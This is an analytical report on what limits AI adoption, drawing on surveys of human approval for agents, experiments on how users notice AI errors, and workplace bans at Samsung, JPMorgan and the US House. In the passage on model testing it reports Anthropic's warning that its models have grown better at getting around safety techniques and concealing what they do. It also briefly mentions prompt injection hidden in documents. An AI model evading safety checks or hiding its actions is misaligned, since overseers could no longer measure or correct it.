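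Company leaders appear to tolerate failures in their own use of AI more than in their firm's products. In a Bank of Canada (2026) survey with 314 responses, 70% of business leaders used AI in a typical work week, yet more than half of the firms either used it infrequently or did not use it and had no plans to within a year. A leader who drafts a letter with AI reads it before sending it, but a production line or a customer-service system gives fewer chances to check. This difference would fit the model, but a simpler explanation would be that many firms have found no use for AI beyond office work.

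Accuracy may be only part of what holds adopters back. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. They identified four factors that shape whether professionals use a tool: their background, their view of the AI, the consequences for them (such as legal liability), and the effects on other people. Many participants worried about hallucinations, which fall under their view of the AI.

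However, several of the objections would remain even if the error rate fell sharply. One participant said that a person's mistake usually has an explanation, such as a lack of care, while an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain. Another, from the legal field, pointed out that a defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but can't cross-examine a risk score. The lawyer still couldn't question a more accurate score.

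Participants in all four fields also said that people had become more positive about AI as they saw more of it, especially where their organisation supported it. For example, after one hospital gave its clinicians a secure language model, some who had been uninterested began to try it. All 16 participants already used AI at least occasionally, and half rated their knowledge as advanced or expert, so the study provides little evidence about people who refuse it altogether.

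### Human approval for agents

Surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat address most directly whether failures limit depth of use. Its readers and panel members report whether their organisation lets AI agents change software that customers rely on, such as a live website, after automated tests but without human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares the July and August 2026 results.

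| Share of respondents | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes or are building towards them within a year (organisations with agents) | 75% | 56% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future (organisations with agents) | 20% | 42% |
| Use OpenAI's evaluation tools | 31% | 59% |
| Expect human review to be the fastest-growing part of reliability spending | 31% | 30% |
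| Have the final say on buying AI | 44% | 53% |

The 56% in August consists of 32% that already allow unreviewed changes for certain low-risk agents and 24% that are building towards it. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% had seen at least one system pass the tests and then fail customers in the previous 12 months. Plumb concludes that firms now use automated tests to assess AI but do not rely on them as the only approval. This would support premise 1, since firms that had seen tests miss failures would have good reason to keep a human in charge.

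But the change from July to August is weak evidence. VentureBeat surveyed a separate, self-selected group each month. Of the 140 respondents in August, 16% had no autonomous agents, which leaves about 118 for the main result. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way. The 19-point fall is probably too large to be sampling error alone, and Plumb reports that the rise in firms keeping human approval was statistically significant.

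The larger problem is that the two groups of respondents may not be comparable. Reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools nearly doubled within a month, which seems more likely to reflect a change in the mix of respondents than a real change in use. If the groups differed that much in the tools they used, they may also have differed in their attitude to human approval. Plumb checks one possible difference by looking only at people with the final say on buying AI. Among them, the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes still fell from 88% to 61%. The larger number of final buyers in August therefore did not cause the drop, but other differences could have, such as the number of OpenAI customers in each group.

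July may also have been the unusual month. In an earlier survey in the series, VentureBeat found that two-thirds of respondents allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them. The fall from that level to 56% is about ten points, roughly half the fall from July. Spending plans hardly changed between July and August, although a real turn towards caution would probably have shifted them towards human review.

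VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports one finding from the July survey that contradicts premise 1. Firms whose agents had passed tests and then failed customers were the most likely to remove human review. Over the same period, the share of firms that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled from about one in twenty, although failures after passing tests were as common as before. Most of the increase came from firms that had not yet had such a failure.

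Firms that run more agents will have more failures and also more changes waiting for approval, which would explain why firms with failures were the most eager to drop the human check. Having someone approve each change is easy with one agent but impractical with hundreds. On this reading, whether a human approves the work depends on the cost of checking, and the failures result from heavy use. That fits the role of *c* in the model, but the surveys did not measure the cost of checking or how many agents each firm runs.

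Results differ across other surveys on how much work already runs without review. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks and 39% restricted them to supervised or non-core work (Fortune, 2025). In a 2026 survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with revenue above $500 million, more than half said that their teams' AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes without human approval. This held for each of five kinds of AI, from chatbots (59%) to tools that write text or code (54%) (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*).

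The higher figure is partly due to a broad definition that includes older automation, such as software that copies data between forms, which has run unsupervised for years. The figure is also based on what managers believe, and 45% of them believed that their staff use AI output without checking its accuracy or suitability. Ramp's payment data above, in which AI use drops at weekends, suggests that most work done with AI still involves a person.

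### Projects that firms abandon

Firms often blame their own planning or data when they give up on an AI project. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) covers a report that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals. In the Deloitte and HKU survey, the most common specific reasons for disappointing results were uncooperative departments (33%), a lack of quick successes (32%) and poor or missing data (31%). About 45% of the executives said that returns had been lower than expected, and 36% could not estimate them.

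Poor data and AI failures are hard to separate, though. Suppose a shop connects a customer-service agent to a folder that contains last year's refund policy, and the agent promises a customer a refund that is no longer available. The shop records this as a data problem, although the customer was told something false. The AI company could not have prevented it by eliminating hallucinations. Surveys that list "data quality" and "accuracy" separately therefore probably undercount the failures customers experience, though the categories may still correctly show who has to fix them.

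Abandoning an agent also doesn't mean abandoning AI. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* describes a survey by Sinch, a company that sells customer messaging. The survey found that 74% had rolled back an AI agent, but 62% had agents in production and 98% were increasing their investment in AI during 2026. If these figures describe the same group of firms, at least 36% had both rolled back an agent and kept one running. For such firms, a failure delays a particular use but does not show up in the adoption figures.

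### Why stated barriers are weak evidence

Sponsors influence many of these surveys through the choice of questions. Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services paid for the survey of 603 leaders that found limited trust in agents. AvePoint, which sells software for governing company data, commissioned Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). That report found that the share of organisations unable to tell whether staff use unapproved AI tools rose from 6.3% to 17.6% in a year, and concluded that organisations need "a trust layer for AI". The numbers may be accurate, but a company that sells controls has little reason to ask whether customers would rather have a cheaper or more capable model, so readers can't use its survey to compare demand for those things with demand for safety.

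Concern also tends to rise with use, which makes it a poor sign of what prevents use. Among firms in Eurostat's data that had considered AI, the share citing data-protection concerns rose from 48.8% in 2024 to 52.7% in 2025, while the share that found AI not useful fell from 20.7% to 17.8%. Large firms are much more likely than medium-sized ones to use AI, yet Eurostat's figures on reasons and use, combined, imply that about 21% of large firms without AI cited data protection in 2025, compared with about 11% of medium-sized firms without AI.

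People who use AI see more of its failures, and so do their legal and security departments. A firm that has never tried an agent has no reason to think about prompt injection. This could make failures look like a bigger barrier than they are, because the firms that complain most are the ones that adopted AI anyway. But the statistics could also understate the barrier, because they would count a firm that quickly ruled out AI after reading about hallucinations as one that had never considered it.

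Respondents may prefer reasons that reflect well on them. "We are concerned about security" sounds more respectable than "we haven't got round to it", and it commits the firm to nothing. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to a personal AI app and says, "I understand the security implications." This manager could truthfully name security as a serious concern if surveyed, but fixing it would not change the manager's use of AI. In the survey Pogorelec reports, 87% of respondents wanted faster approval of AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective control of AI.

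Small changes in who answers and what the question asks can also change survey results a lot. In Eurostat's data, 5.7% of medium-sized firms gave cost as a reason for not using AI, while half of the small and mid-sized firms in the Eurobarometer survey called investment costs a barrier. Eurostat counts reasons only from non-users that have considered AI, but divides by all firms. Eurobarometer asked about barriers more generally and included staff-management software in its definition of AI. A supplier could cite either figure when arguing about whether price or reliability matters more.

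Official US data allows a partial check of what firms say against what they do. A U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, summarised by TechInformed, compared businesses' expectations of using AI with their actual use six months later. By late 2025, the expectations were accurate. Slightly more than 20% of businesses expected to be using AI in six months, and by spring 2026 slightly more than 21% were. In 2023, businesses had expected the share using AI to grow by over a quarter, but it grew by 14%.

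The reasons early adopters gave for using AI were a much worse guide, and did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. This result doesn't transfer directly to reasons for avoiding AI, but it suggests asking firms what they expect to do rather than why. A survey could ask the same firms, before and after a supplier's fix, whether they expect to use AI in the next six months and how much of its work they expect to leave unchecked, without mentioning failures.

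## Whether buyers notice when a system improves

A fix that customers can't see gives them no reason to buy or use more AI, so the demand route needs premise 2, that buyers can tell when failures become rarer. The experiments give this premise mixed support. People who can see an accuracy score choose better AI systems but don't use AI more often. When people have only their own experience to go on, they adjust slowly and too little. Nobody appears to have tested the premise by changing the accuracy of a real product.

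### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers can't tell a bad car, or lemon, from a good one, so both sell at the same price. Buyers offer only what an average car is worth, which may be less than the owners of good cars will accept. As those owners withdraw, the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

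Suppose a reliable AI system is worth $27 a month to a customer, an unreliable one is worth $4.50, and customers can't tell them apart. If 30% of systems are unreliable, customers will pay up to $20.25. A supplier that spends $18 a month per customer on a reliable system makes a profit. If 60% are unreliable, customers will pay only $13.50, and the same supplier loses money.

This also removes most of the reward for a fix. If one of ten equal-sized suppliers makes its unreliable system reliable, its customers are $22.50 better off. But buyers can't tell which supplier improved, so all ten can charge $2.25 more. The supplier that paid for the fix gets a tenth of the benefit, and its rivals get the rest.

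AI companies have known brands and repeat customers, so the argument holds fully only if those customers can't learn about a system's quality from experience, from each other or from published tests.

### An experiment with hidden quality

*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people cope with such a market. In three tasks of ten rounds each, 330 people recruited online decided whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. In each round, they either answered themselves or delegated the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned 30 coins (about ten cents) for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and learned the result immediately. The ten systems changed after every round, so nobody could find a good one and stay with it.

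Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and the researchers didn't tell participants how many. Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the bad ones. Those bad systems were like products that do well on a benchmark and badly in practice. One group also saw a rating of each system's training data, which identified all the bad ones. This full-disclosure group had 30 people, and the other six groups had 50 each.

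Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own. The design implies the following chances of a right answer from delegating:

| Bad systems out of ten | Choosing at random | Choosing among systems with a high score | Choosing with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67.5% | 80.6% | Not tested |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | Not tested |
| 9 | 22.5% | 33.8% | 90% |

A participant who cared only about money should have always delegated when three systems were bad, delegated when six were bad only if the scores were visible, and delegated when nine were bad only under full disclosure.

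Participants delegated less when more systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. The published counts imply that the groups with and without scores, taken together, delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. Participants without scores overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Their estimates didn't improve much over the 30 rounds.

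Showing people accuracy scores had no significant effect on how often they delegated, but it did change which systems they chose. With three bad systems, participants who saw scores earned 36 more coins per task than those who didn't, or just over one extra right answer in ten. With six bad systems they earned 24 more, and with nine the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Full disclosure worked much better, and participants almost always avoided the bad systems. But they delegated only 57.7% of decisions, even though a system that was right 90% of the time was available in every round. This cost them 147 coins on average, or about five right answers out of 30. Overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI could all explain the low delegation, and the experiment can't separate them. The sample was also small, with 30 people.

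For premise 2, this suggests that a visible score helps the better supplier win customers from the worse one without increasing total AI use. Better quality did go with more use, since delegation was 12 points higher with three bad systems than with six. But that difference is equivalent to a randomly chosen system going from 45% right to 67.5%, and few real fixes are that large.

The experiment tests only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument. The sellers were simulated and the price was fixed, so good suppliers couldn't leave. The bad systems were also unrealistically bad, since they were right only 15% of the time on yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss would be right half the time. It is harder for a customer to tell a 2% error rate from a 4% one, though the customer can keep using the same product.

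### Noticing errors in everyday use

People who judge an AI system by experience can notice a drop in errors only if they were noticing the errors before. Suppose a person asks a chatbot 50 questions a month, 4% of the answers contain a hallucination, and the person spots one in three of them. They would notice about eight hallucinations a year, or about four after a fix that halves the rate. Numbers this small vary a lot by luck, so there is about a 15% chance that the person will notice at least as many hallucinations in the year after the fix as in the year before. A firm that pools the records of 100 such employees would see the count fall from about 67 a month to 33, and would know within weeks that the system had improved.

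Many users also don't seem to lose trust in chatbots because of hallucinations. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. About 68% of those who used chatbots said they had come across a hallucination, 18% said they had not and 14% weren't sure. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant loss.

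The 31% probably overstates the effect of everyday hallucinations, because some people lost trust only when they saw the example in the survey. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and now wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

Reported use changed much less than trust. Two participants said they now relied on AI less, and a few others had gone back to ordinary web searches for facts. More may have cut back without mentioning it, since the questions were open and optional. Ryser and colleagues also found that 38% always checked the answers, 51% checked some and 11% never did. A quarter checked more when more was at stake. If people like these noticed a fix at all, it would more plausibly lead them to check less than to ask more questions.

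Unlike buyers, customers who meet AI through an organisation, such as an airline's or a hospital's chatbot, didn't choose the supplier. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 studies that bear on how people treat such advisers, and found few direct studies in real settings. General warnings that the AI can make mistakes had the weakest effects. In one trial, such a warning didn't change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnoses. Citing sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Explanations made people more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

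Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy in these studies. In one that Blanchard and colleagues describe, people who used AI search to compare cars enjoyed it more even when their decisions were less accurate. An organisation that judges its chatbot by customer ratings could miss an improvement, or reward a change that makes the chatbot worse.

A model can also improve without its users getting better results. In one trial covered by the review, 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. The AI models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual methods. The models were from 2024, and current ones may be easier to work with, but fixing the models' failures in the remaining 5% or so of cases would have made hardly any difference to those users.

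An organisation that buys an AI system has a stronger reason than its customers to notice errors, because it may have to pay for them. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, rejecting the airline's claim that the chatbot was a separate entity. An organisation can also test the system on its own questions before and after an update, which few customers would do.

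### Algorithm aversion

People who notice errors may react too strongly to them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which 2,367 participants forecast either how well business students would do or how US states ranked by airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, usually their own. The model was more accurate in every experiment, and on the airline task people's average error was nearly twice the model's.

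Participants who had seen the model's results, and therefore its mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even though 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better than the person. Seeing the person's larger mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

If AI customers behave like this, halving the number of errors may win few customers back, because they will still see some errors. But Dietvorst and colleagues compared people who saw the model's results with people who didn't. They did not make the comparison that matters for a fix, between a model that errs often and one that errs rarely.

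*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 577 US adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use it, with a $0.50 reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21. So people respond gradually to error rates, which is more favorable to premise 2 than outright rejection after the first mistake would be.

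The response was small, though, with bids falling by only $0.06. Bidders who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate shown, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid close to $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25, a drop of $0.20. Participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own ability as well as the AI's, which would explain part of the difference. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams also made no significant difference. On this evidence, uneven performance of the kind Gans models doesn't by itself put people off.

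A little control over the output seems to matter more than accuracy. In the follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 participants that a model's forecasts of students' test scores were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants couldn't change the forecasts, 32% chose to use the model. That rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could overrule half of them. In a second study of 816 people, 47% chose a fixed model, while about 70% chose an adjustable one, whether the limit was 10, 5 or 2 percentiles.

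The adjustable models were no more accurate, but people used them more and made better forecasts as a result. An AI company might therefore increase use more by letting customers edit a draft or veto an agent's action than by making expensive reductions in errors.

This may also explain why algorithm aversion hasn't stopped people from using chatbots, which often make visible mistakes. A chatbot's answer is a suggestion that the user can change, ignore or ask for again. An agent that acts without approval is much closer to the fixed model that two-thirds of participants turned down.

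For some tasks, accuracy may not be the main thing people want. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People preferred AI to a human only when they both saw it as more capable and felt the task didn't need personal treatment. Many patients still prefer a doctor to a more accurate AI for skin cancer, so making the AI even more accurate may not change their preference.

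### Field experiments

No published field experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given randomly chosen customers a more accurate version of a generative AI product and measured how much they used it. Companies constantly run randomised tests on their products, so the data probably exists, but they rarely publish it. According to a forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, OpenAI checks for regressions in its coding tool Codex by tracking user retention by the hour. If that is right, OpenAI believes users react quickly when quality drops.

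The published experiments mostly vary access or features rather than how often the system makes errors. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) randomised which employees got a licence for Microsoft's Copilot, and *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied customer-service staff at Alibaba who gained access to AI. Both can show the effect of access, but not of fewer errors. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) compared versions of a nutrition chatbot with different features, and use fell over the weeks in every group, with little consistent difference between them.

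The clearest sign that customers respond to quality comes from property search. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a trial in April and May 2026 in which half of the users of a property-search service saw listings that an AI model had put in a better order. They clicked on listings 5.3% more often than the other half. Users didn't have to notice the improvement, since a better list attracts more clicks. Some fixes to chatbots could also raise use without being noticed, but clicking on a listing is free, and putting listings in a better order is quite different from reducing invented facts.

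*Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) reports a field experiment with an AI that gives parenting advice. When two answers were equally unhelpful, the one less like what a human would say reduced trust more. A supplier might therefore gain more trust by fixing its AI's strangest errors than by fixing its most common ones. Anthis and colleagues found no such penalty for failures on easy diagrams, so the effect may depend on the task.

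Researchers can vary what people are told about AI more easily than they can vary AI itself. *The Effect of Beliefs on Generative-AI Adoption by Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) is a registered trial that gives entrepreneurs different accounts of what AI can do and then measures whether they adopt it. The registration includes no results.

Suppliers themselves find it hard to isolate the effect of a model's quality on its use, because a new model usually arrives along with marketing and news coverage. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026), a Google paper, describes this problem and proposes a solution based on the fact that updates improve some abilities more than others. If a new version is much better at coding and only slightly better at writing, and coders' use then grows more than writers', the difference is evidence that quality caused the extra growth.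 On synthetic data, the method recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect before a correction for measurement error, and nearly all of it afterwards. These tests don't show how large the effect is for real users.

Even a randomised test can mislead if it tracks the wrong outcome. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which two models help people write emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of the first, routine requests. The better model's drafts are more often excellent, so its users go on to ask for difficult emails, such as one raising a concern about their team's direction. As a result, the better model succeeds on 81.1% of all requests and the weaker model on 86.7%, even though the better model is at least as good at both kinds of email. A company that chose by success rate would pick the weaker model.

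Li notes that an experiment may miss an improvement at first because users still avoid the task, which is Gans's abstention trap. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, found that people who tried a wider variety of inputs in their first sessions kept using the chatbot for longer. This is only a correlation, and curious people may just be keener on AI. But if early habits persist, a fix would reach new users faster than existing ones.

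Existing users may also need to change how they work to get the full benefit. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* describes an experiment with 3,750 participants in which about half of the gain from a better model, on a task with a clear goal, came from people rewriting their instructions to suit it. A firm that keeps its old instructions after an upgrade could get only about half of the improvement and conclude that little had changed.

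### Whether laboratory choices predict purchases

Laboratory experiments probably exaggerate how well people notice quality. Participants in the lemons experiment learned after every round whether the answer was right, while someone who asks a chatbot about tax law may never find out. People who bid on the diagram tool saw a summary of its error rate before bidding.

Experiments also leave out most of the ways real buyers learn. A firm can run a trial for months, ask other customers, read reviews and cancel. It uses the same product every day, whereas Erlei and colleagues replaced all ten systems after each round. A firm buying for 1,000 employees has far more reason to investigate than a participant with ten cents at stake.

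Laboratory participants decide task by task whether to delegate, which is much more like an employee deciding whether to open a chatbot the firm already pays for than a manager choosing a supplier. These results are therefore better evidence about how much people use AI than about adoption or supplier share. The finding most likely to carry over outside the laboratory is that people delegate less than they should even when they know a system is good, since it held when participants could see the system's quality and had money at stake.

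### Benchmarks and certificates

Public benchmarks would solve the lemons problem if a high score reliably meant a good product, but in the lemons experiment it did only when most products were already good. When three of ten systems are bad, a high score raises the chance that a system is good from 70% to 87.5%. When nine are bad, it raises the chance from 10% to 25%, so most systems with high scores are still bad.

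Benchmark scores seem to track something that users perceive. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) analysed randomised comparisons from LMArena, a website where people see answers from two AI models and pick the better one. People generally preferred models with higher benchmark scores, but their tastes differed mainly over style, such as length, tone and formatting. Comparing two answers side by side is also much easier than remembering whether last month's answers were worse.

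Erlei and colleagues point out that sellers often publish their favourable test results and bury or complicate the rest. This departs from the theory that suppliers of good products should publish their results voluntarily, because customers would take silence as a bad sign. An AI company can choose among many benchmarks, and a buyer who sees one high score doesn't know which scores are missing. A single accuracy score also doesn't show how consistent a system is, which Rabanser and colleagues measured.

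Independent ratings have changed what buyers choose in other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades led customers to cleaner restaurants and that published ratings affected which health insurance plans people joined. Ratings of healthcare providers also influenced patients, but they led some providers to choose patients who would help their scores. An AI developer could similarly train its model to do well on a certifier's test.

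Restaurants are much easier to grade than AI systems. A kitchen will probably be much the same a month after an inspection, but an AI system may change with each update, and its error rate depends on what the customer asks. A useful certificate would have to name the version and the kind of task it covers, and expire when either changes. Where an organisation's purchasing rules require a certificate, it could affect adoption even if no user reads it.

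## What organisations require before they allow AI

When a security, legal or purchasing department has to approve an AI product, fixing a failure helps adoption only if it addresses that department's objection. The best-known workplace bans were about where data goes, rather than wrong answers.

### The steps of a review

Reviews differ, but most cover how the supplier handles data, which security certificates it holds, how the model performs in tests and who pays if something goes wrong. For example, a hospital considering an assistant that summarises patients' records might check how the supplier would handle those records.

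A hospital's privacy staff ask what the AI supplier stores, for how long, who can read it and whether the supplier uses it to train future models. This check addresses leaks of confidential text that staff give to the supplier, but not errors such as an assistant making up an allergy the patient doesn't have.

The security team then asks for evidence from outside auditors, such as a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Auditors check how the supplier controls access to its systems, so the audit catches careless suppliers. It mostly misses prompt injection, because that attack comes in text the hospital itself gives the assistant, such as a referral letter.

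Testing the model on old records is the only check that measures hallucinations on the hospital's own work. Testers can also plant attacks in the records. But rare failures get through. If the assistant makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 summaries, a test on 500 records has a 95% chance of finding none. In VentureBeat's August survey, most organisations that test AI had seen a system pass its tests and then fail customers.

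Tests are also useful only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing what they are doing, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A hospital with 500 old records will find alignment harder to measure than the developer does.

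Finally, lawyers negotiate who pays for mistakes. This changes how much of the loss *L* falls on the hospital, though it doesn't prevent failures. Air Canada, for example, was held liable for what its chatbot told a customer, and a contract could have passed some of that cost to the chatbot's supplier.

| Check | Failures it can catch | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Leaks through the supplier's storage or training | Hallucinations, misbehaviour |
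| Security certificates | Break-ins made possible by weak controls at the supplier | Prompt injection, hallucinations |
| Model testing | Frequent hallucinations, known attacks, common misbehaviour | Rare failures, new attacks |
| Liability terms | None, but they move the cost | All |

A product has to pass every check, so a fix helps only if it addresses one the product is failing. A hospital won't approve an assistant just because it hallucinates half as often if the supplier still insists on training on patients' records. A contract that forbids such training can settle that objection without changing the model.

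### Workplace bans and what ended them

Samsung Electronics banned staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools in May 2023, according to *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023). One employee had reportedly uploaded confidential source code to get help with a faulty database, and another had shared an entire meeting to have ChatGPT write the minutes. The problem was that OpenAI could use what people typed to train its models; ChatGPT hadn't malfunctioned in either case. Making ChatGPT more accurate would not have met this objection, and might have tempted more employees to upload company information.

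OpenAI had announced a fix for this in late April, just before the ban. Users would be able to opt out of having their conversations used for training, and OpenAI would exclude business subscribers' conversations automatically. It launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for large organisations, that August. Samsung had called its ban temporary, but its device division, which makes phones and appliances, didn't open ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to staff until June 12, 2026, about 37 months after the ban. In the meantime, Samsung encouraged staff to use its own AI system, Gauss.

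Samsung's stated reasons for the change were mostly about usefulness. According to Nam (2026), in *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, the company wanted to let staff choose the best tool for their work and to speed up its use of AI. Its executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, had recently called for faster change and more use of outside AI services. OpenAI gives more credit to protection, saying in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that data protection, access management and security controls let staff use AI within Samsung's security policies. OpenAI was announcing one of its largest business deals, so it had an obvious reason to stress the features it sells to such customers.

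Samsung's chip division was slightly slower than its device division to allow outside AI services. It had no date for doing so when the device division began allowing them. By August, its System LSI business had started using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's chip division is using Claude AI to speed up development*.

At least one bank restricted ChatGPT without a failure to respond to. Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023) names Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo among the lenders that banned it around February 2023. Bank of America added it to a routine reminder about unauthorised apps such as WhatsApp. Retail Banker International, a trade publication, reports that JPMorgan also restricted ChatGPT, as part of its ordinary controls on third-party software, and that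 no incident prompted this. Such controls block new software until someone has reviewed it, even if it rarely fails.

About 18 months later, JPMorgan let staff use generative AI through a system it controlled. InvestmentNews' *JPMorgan is joining Wall Street's AI productivity war* (2024) describes LLM Suite, an assistant that the bank gave to more than 60,000 employees as a gateway to outside models. The first models came from OpenAI, whose product the bank had restricted, but employees used them inside the bank's own secure environment. JPMorganChase says LLM Suite reached 200,000 users within eight months, partly because employees wanted it. That figure counts people with access, so it doesn't show how much they used it.

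In March 2024, the US House of Representatives barred staff from using Microsoft Copilot because its cybersecurity office thought the tool could leak House data to unapproved cloud services. Microsoft said it was working on versions that would meet the government's security requirements. In September 2025, Speaker Mike Johnson announced that House staff would get Copilot, with added legal and data protections.

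| Organisation | Restricted | Reopened | Gap | What staff could then use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | February 2023 | Summer 2024 | About 18 months | The bank's own gateway to outside models |
| US House | March 2024 | September 2025 | About 18 months | Copilot with added protections |
| Samsung device division | May 2023 | June 2026 | About 37 months | Three outside products |

Data protection looks necessary for lifting these bans, but the timing depended at least as much on how badly the organisation wanted the tool. None of the three organisations let staff use ordinary consumer accounts. But JPMorgan took about a year to lift its ban after ChatGPT Enterprise launched, and Samsung took nearly three years. Some of that time probably went on reviews and on building in-house tools. The models also became much more capable over the same period, so keeping a ban meant giving up more.

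The hedge fund Citadel's case suggests that a determined buyer didn't need to wait. Citadel was negotiating a firm-wide ChatGPT licence in March 2023, while large banks were banning the product, according to the New York State society of accountants (NYSSCPA, 2023). Its founder, Ken Griffin, expected ChatGPT to help with writing code, translating software and analysing information.

### Unapproved use during the bans

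Many employees used the tools anyway. NYSSCPA cites a survey by the social network Fishbowl in which 43% of workers had used AI tools for work, and 68% of those, or about 29% of all respondents, hadn't told their bosses. The share among all workers may have been lower, because people who answer a survey about AI on a social network are probably keener on it than most. ThinkAdvisor (2023) describes a salesperson at a US bank who used ChatGPT on a personal device to get an overview of a client, which was quicker than searching the internet.

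Secret use makes the effect of lifting a ban look larger than it is. Suppose 290 of a firm's 1,000 employees secretly use a chatbot despite a ban. The firm then buys a protected version, and 500 employees use it, including those 290. The firm's records show 500 new users, but only 210 people started using AI because of the change. Payment data would also count the firm as a new adopter, although its employees were already using AI.

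Unapproved use also weakens the security case for a ban. Employees who switch to personal accounts may be giving the same confidential text to a supplier that promises less about how it will use it. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, cites a Cisco finding that 27% of organisations had at least temporarily banned public generative AI tools. A ban reduces leaks only if it stops more use than it pushes onto personal accounts. Osterman Research found that a growing share of employers don't know whether their staff use unapproved tools, so they may not be able to tell whether a ban is reducing leaks.

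### Current rules

Permission to use AI increasingly depends on rules that apply to many buyers at once. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued two memoranda to US federal agencies, one on using AI and one on buying it. They required agencies to test AI before using it in decisions with serious effects on people, such as those about benefits, and to stop suppliers from training public models on non-public government data without consent. A third memorandum, in December 2025, required the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

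Cloud services also need approval under FedRAMP, the federal security programme, whose reviews other agencies can reuse. This is the clearest way compliance could speed up purchases, because a second agency doesn't have to start from nothing. But FedRAMP reviews security, so a service can pass even if its model invents facts.

The EU's AI Act covers accuracy more directly. It requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education, to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Most of these duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for most high-risk uses, and August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Buyers who expect a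 later deadline have less reason to insist on the paperwork now, so the prospect of delay probably weakened the Act's early effect on purchasing.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that the supplier has a process for finding and handling risks, but it doesn't give an error rate for any version of the system or kind of task.

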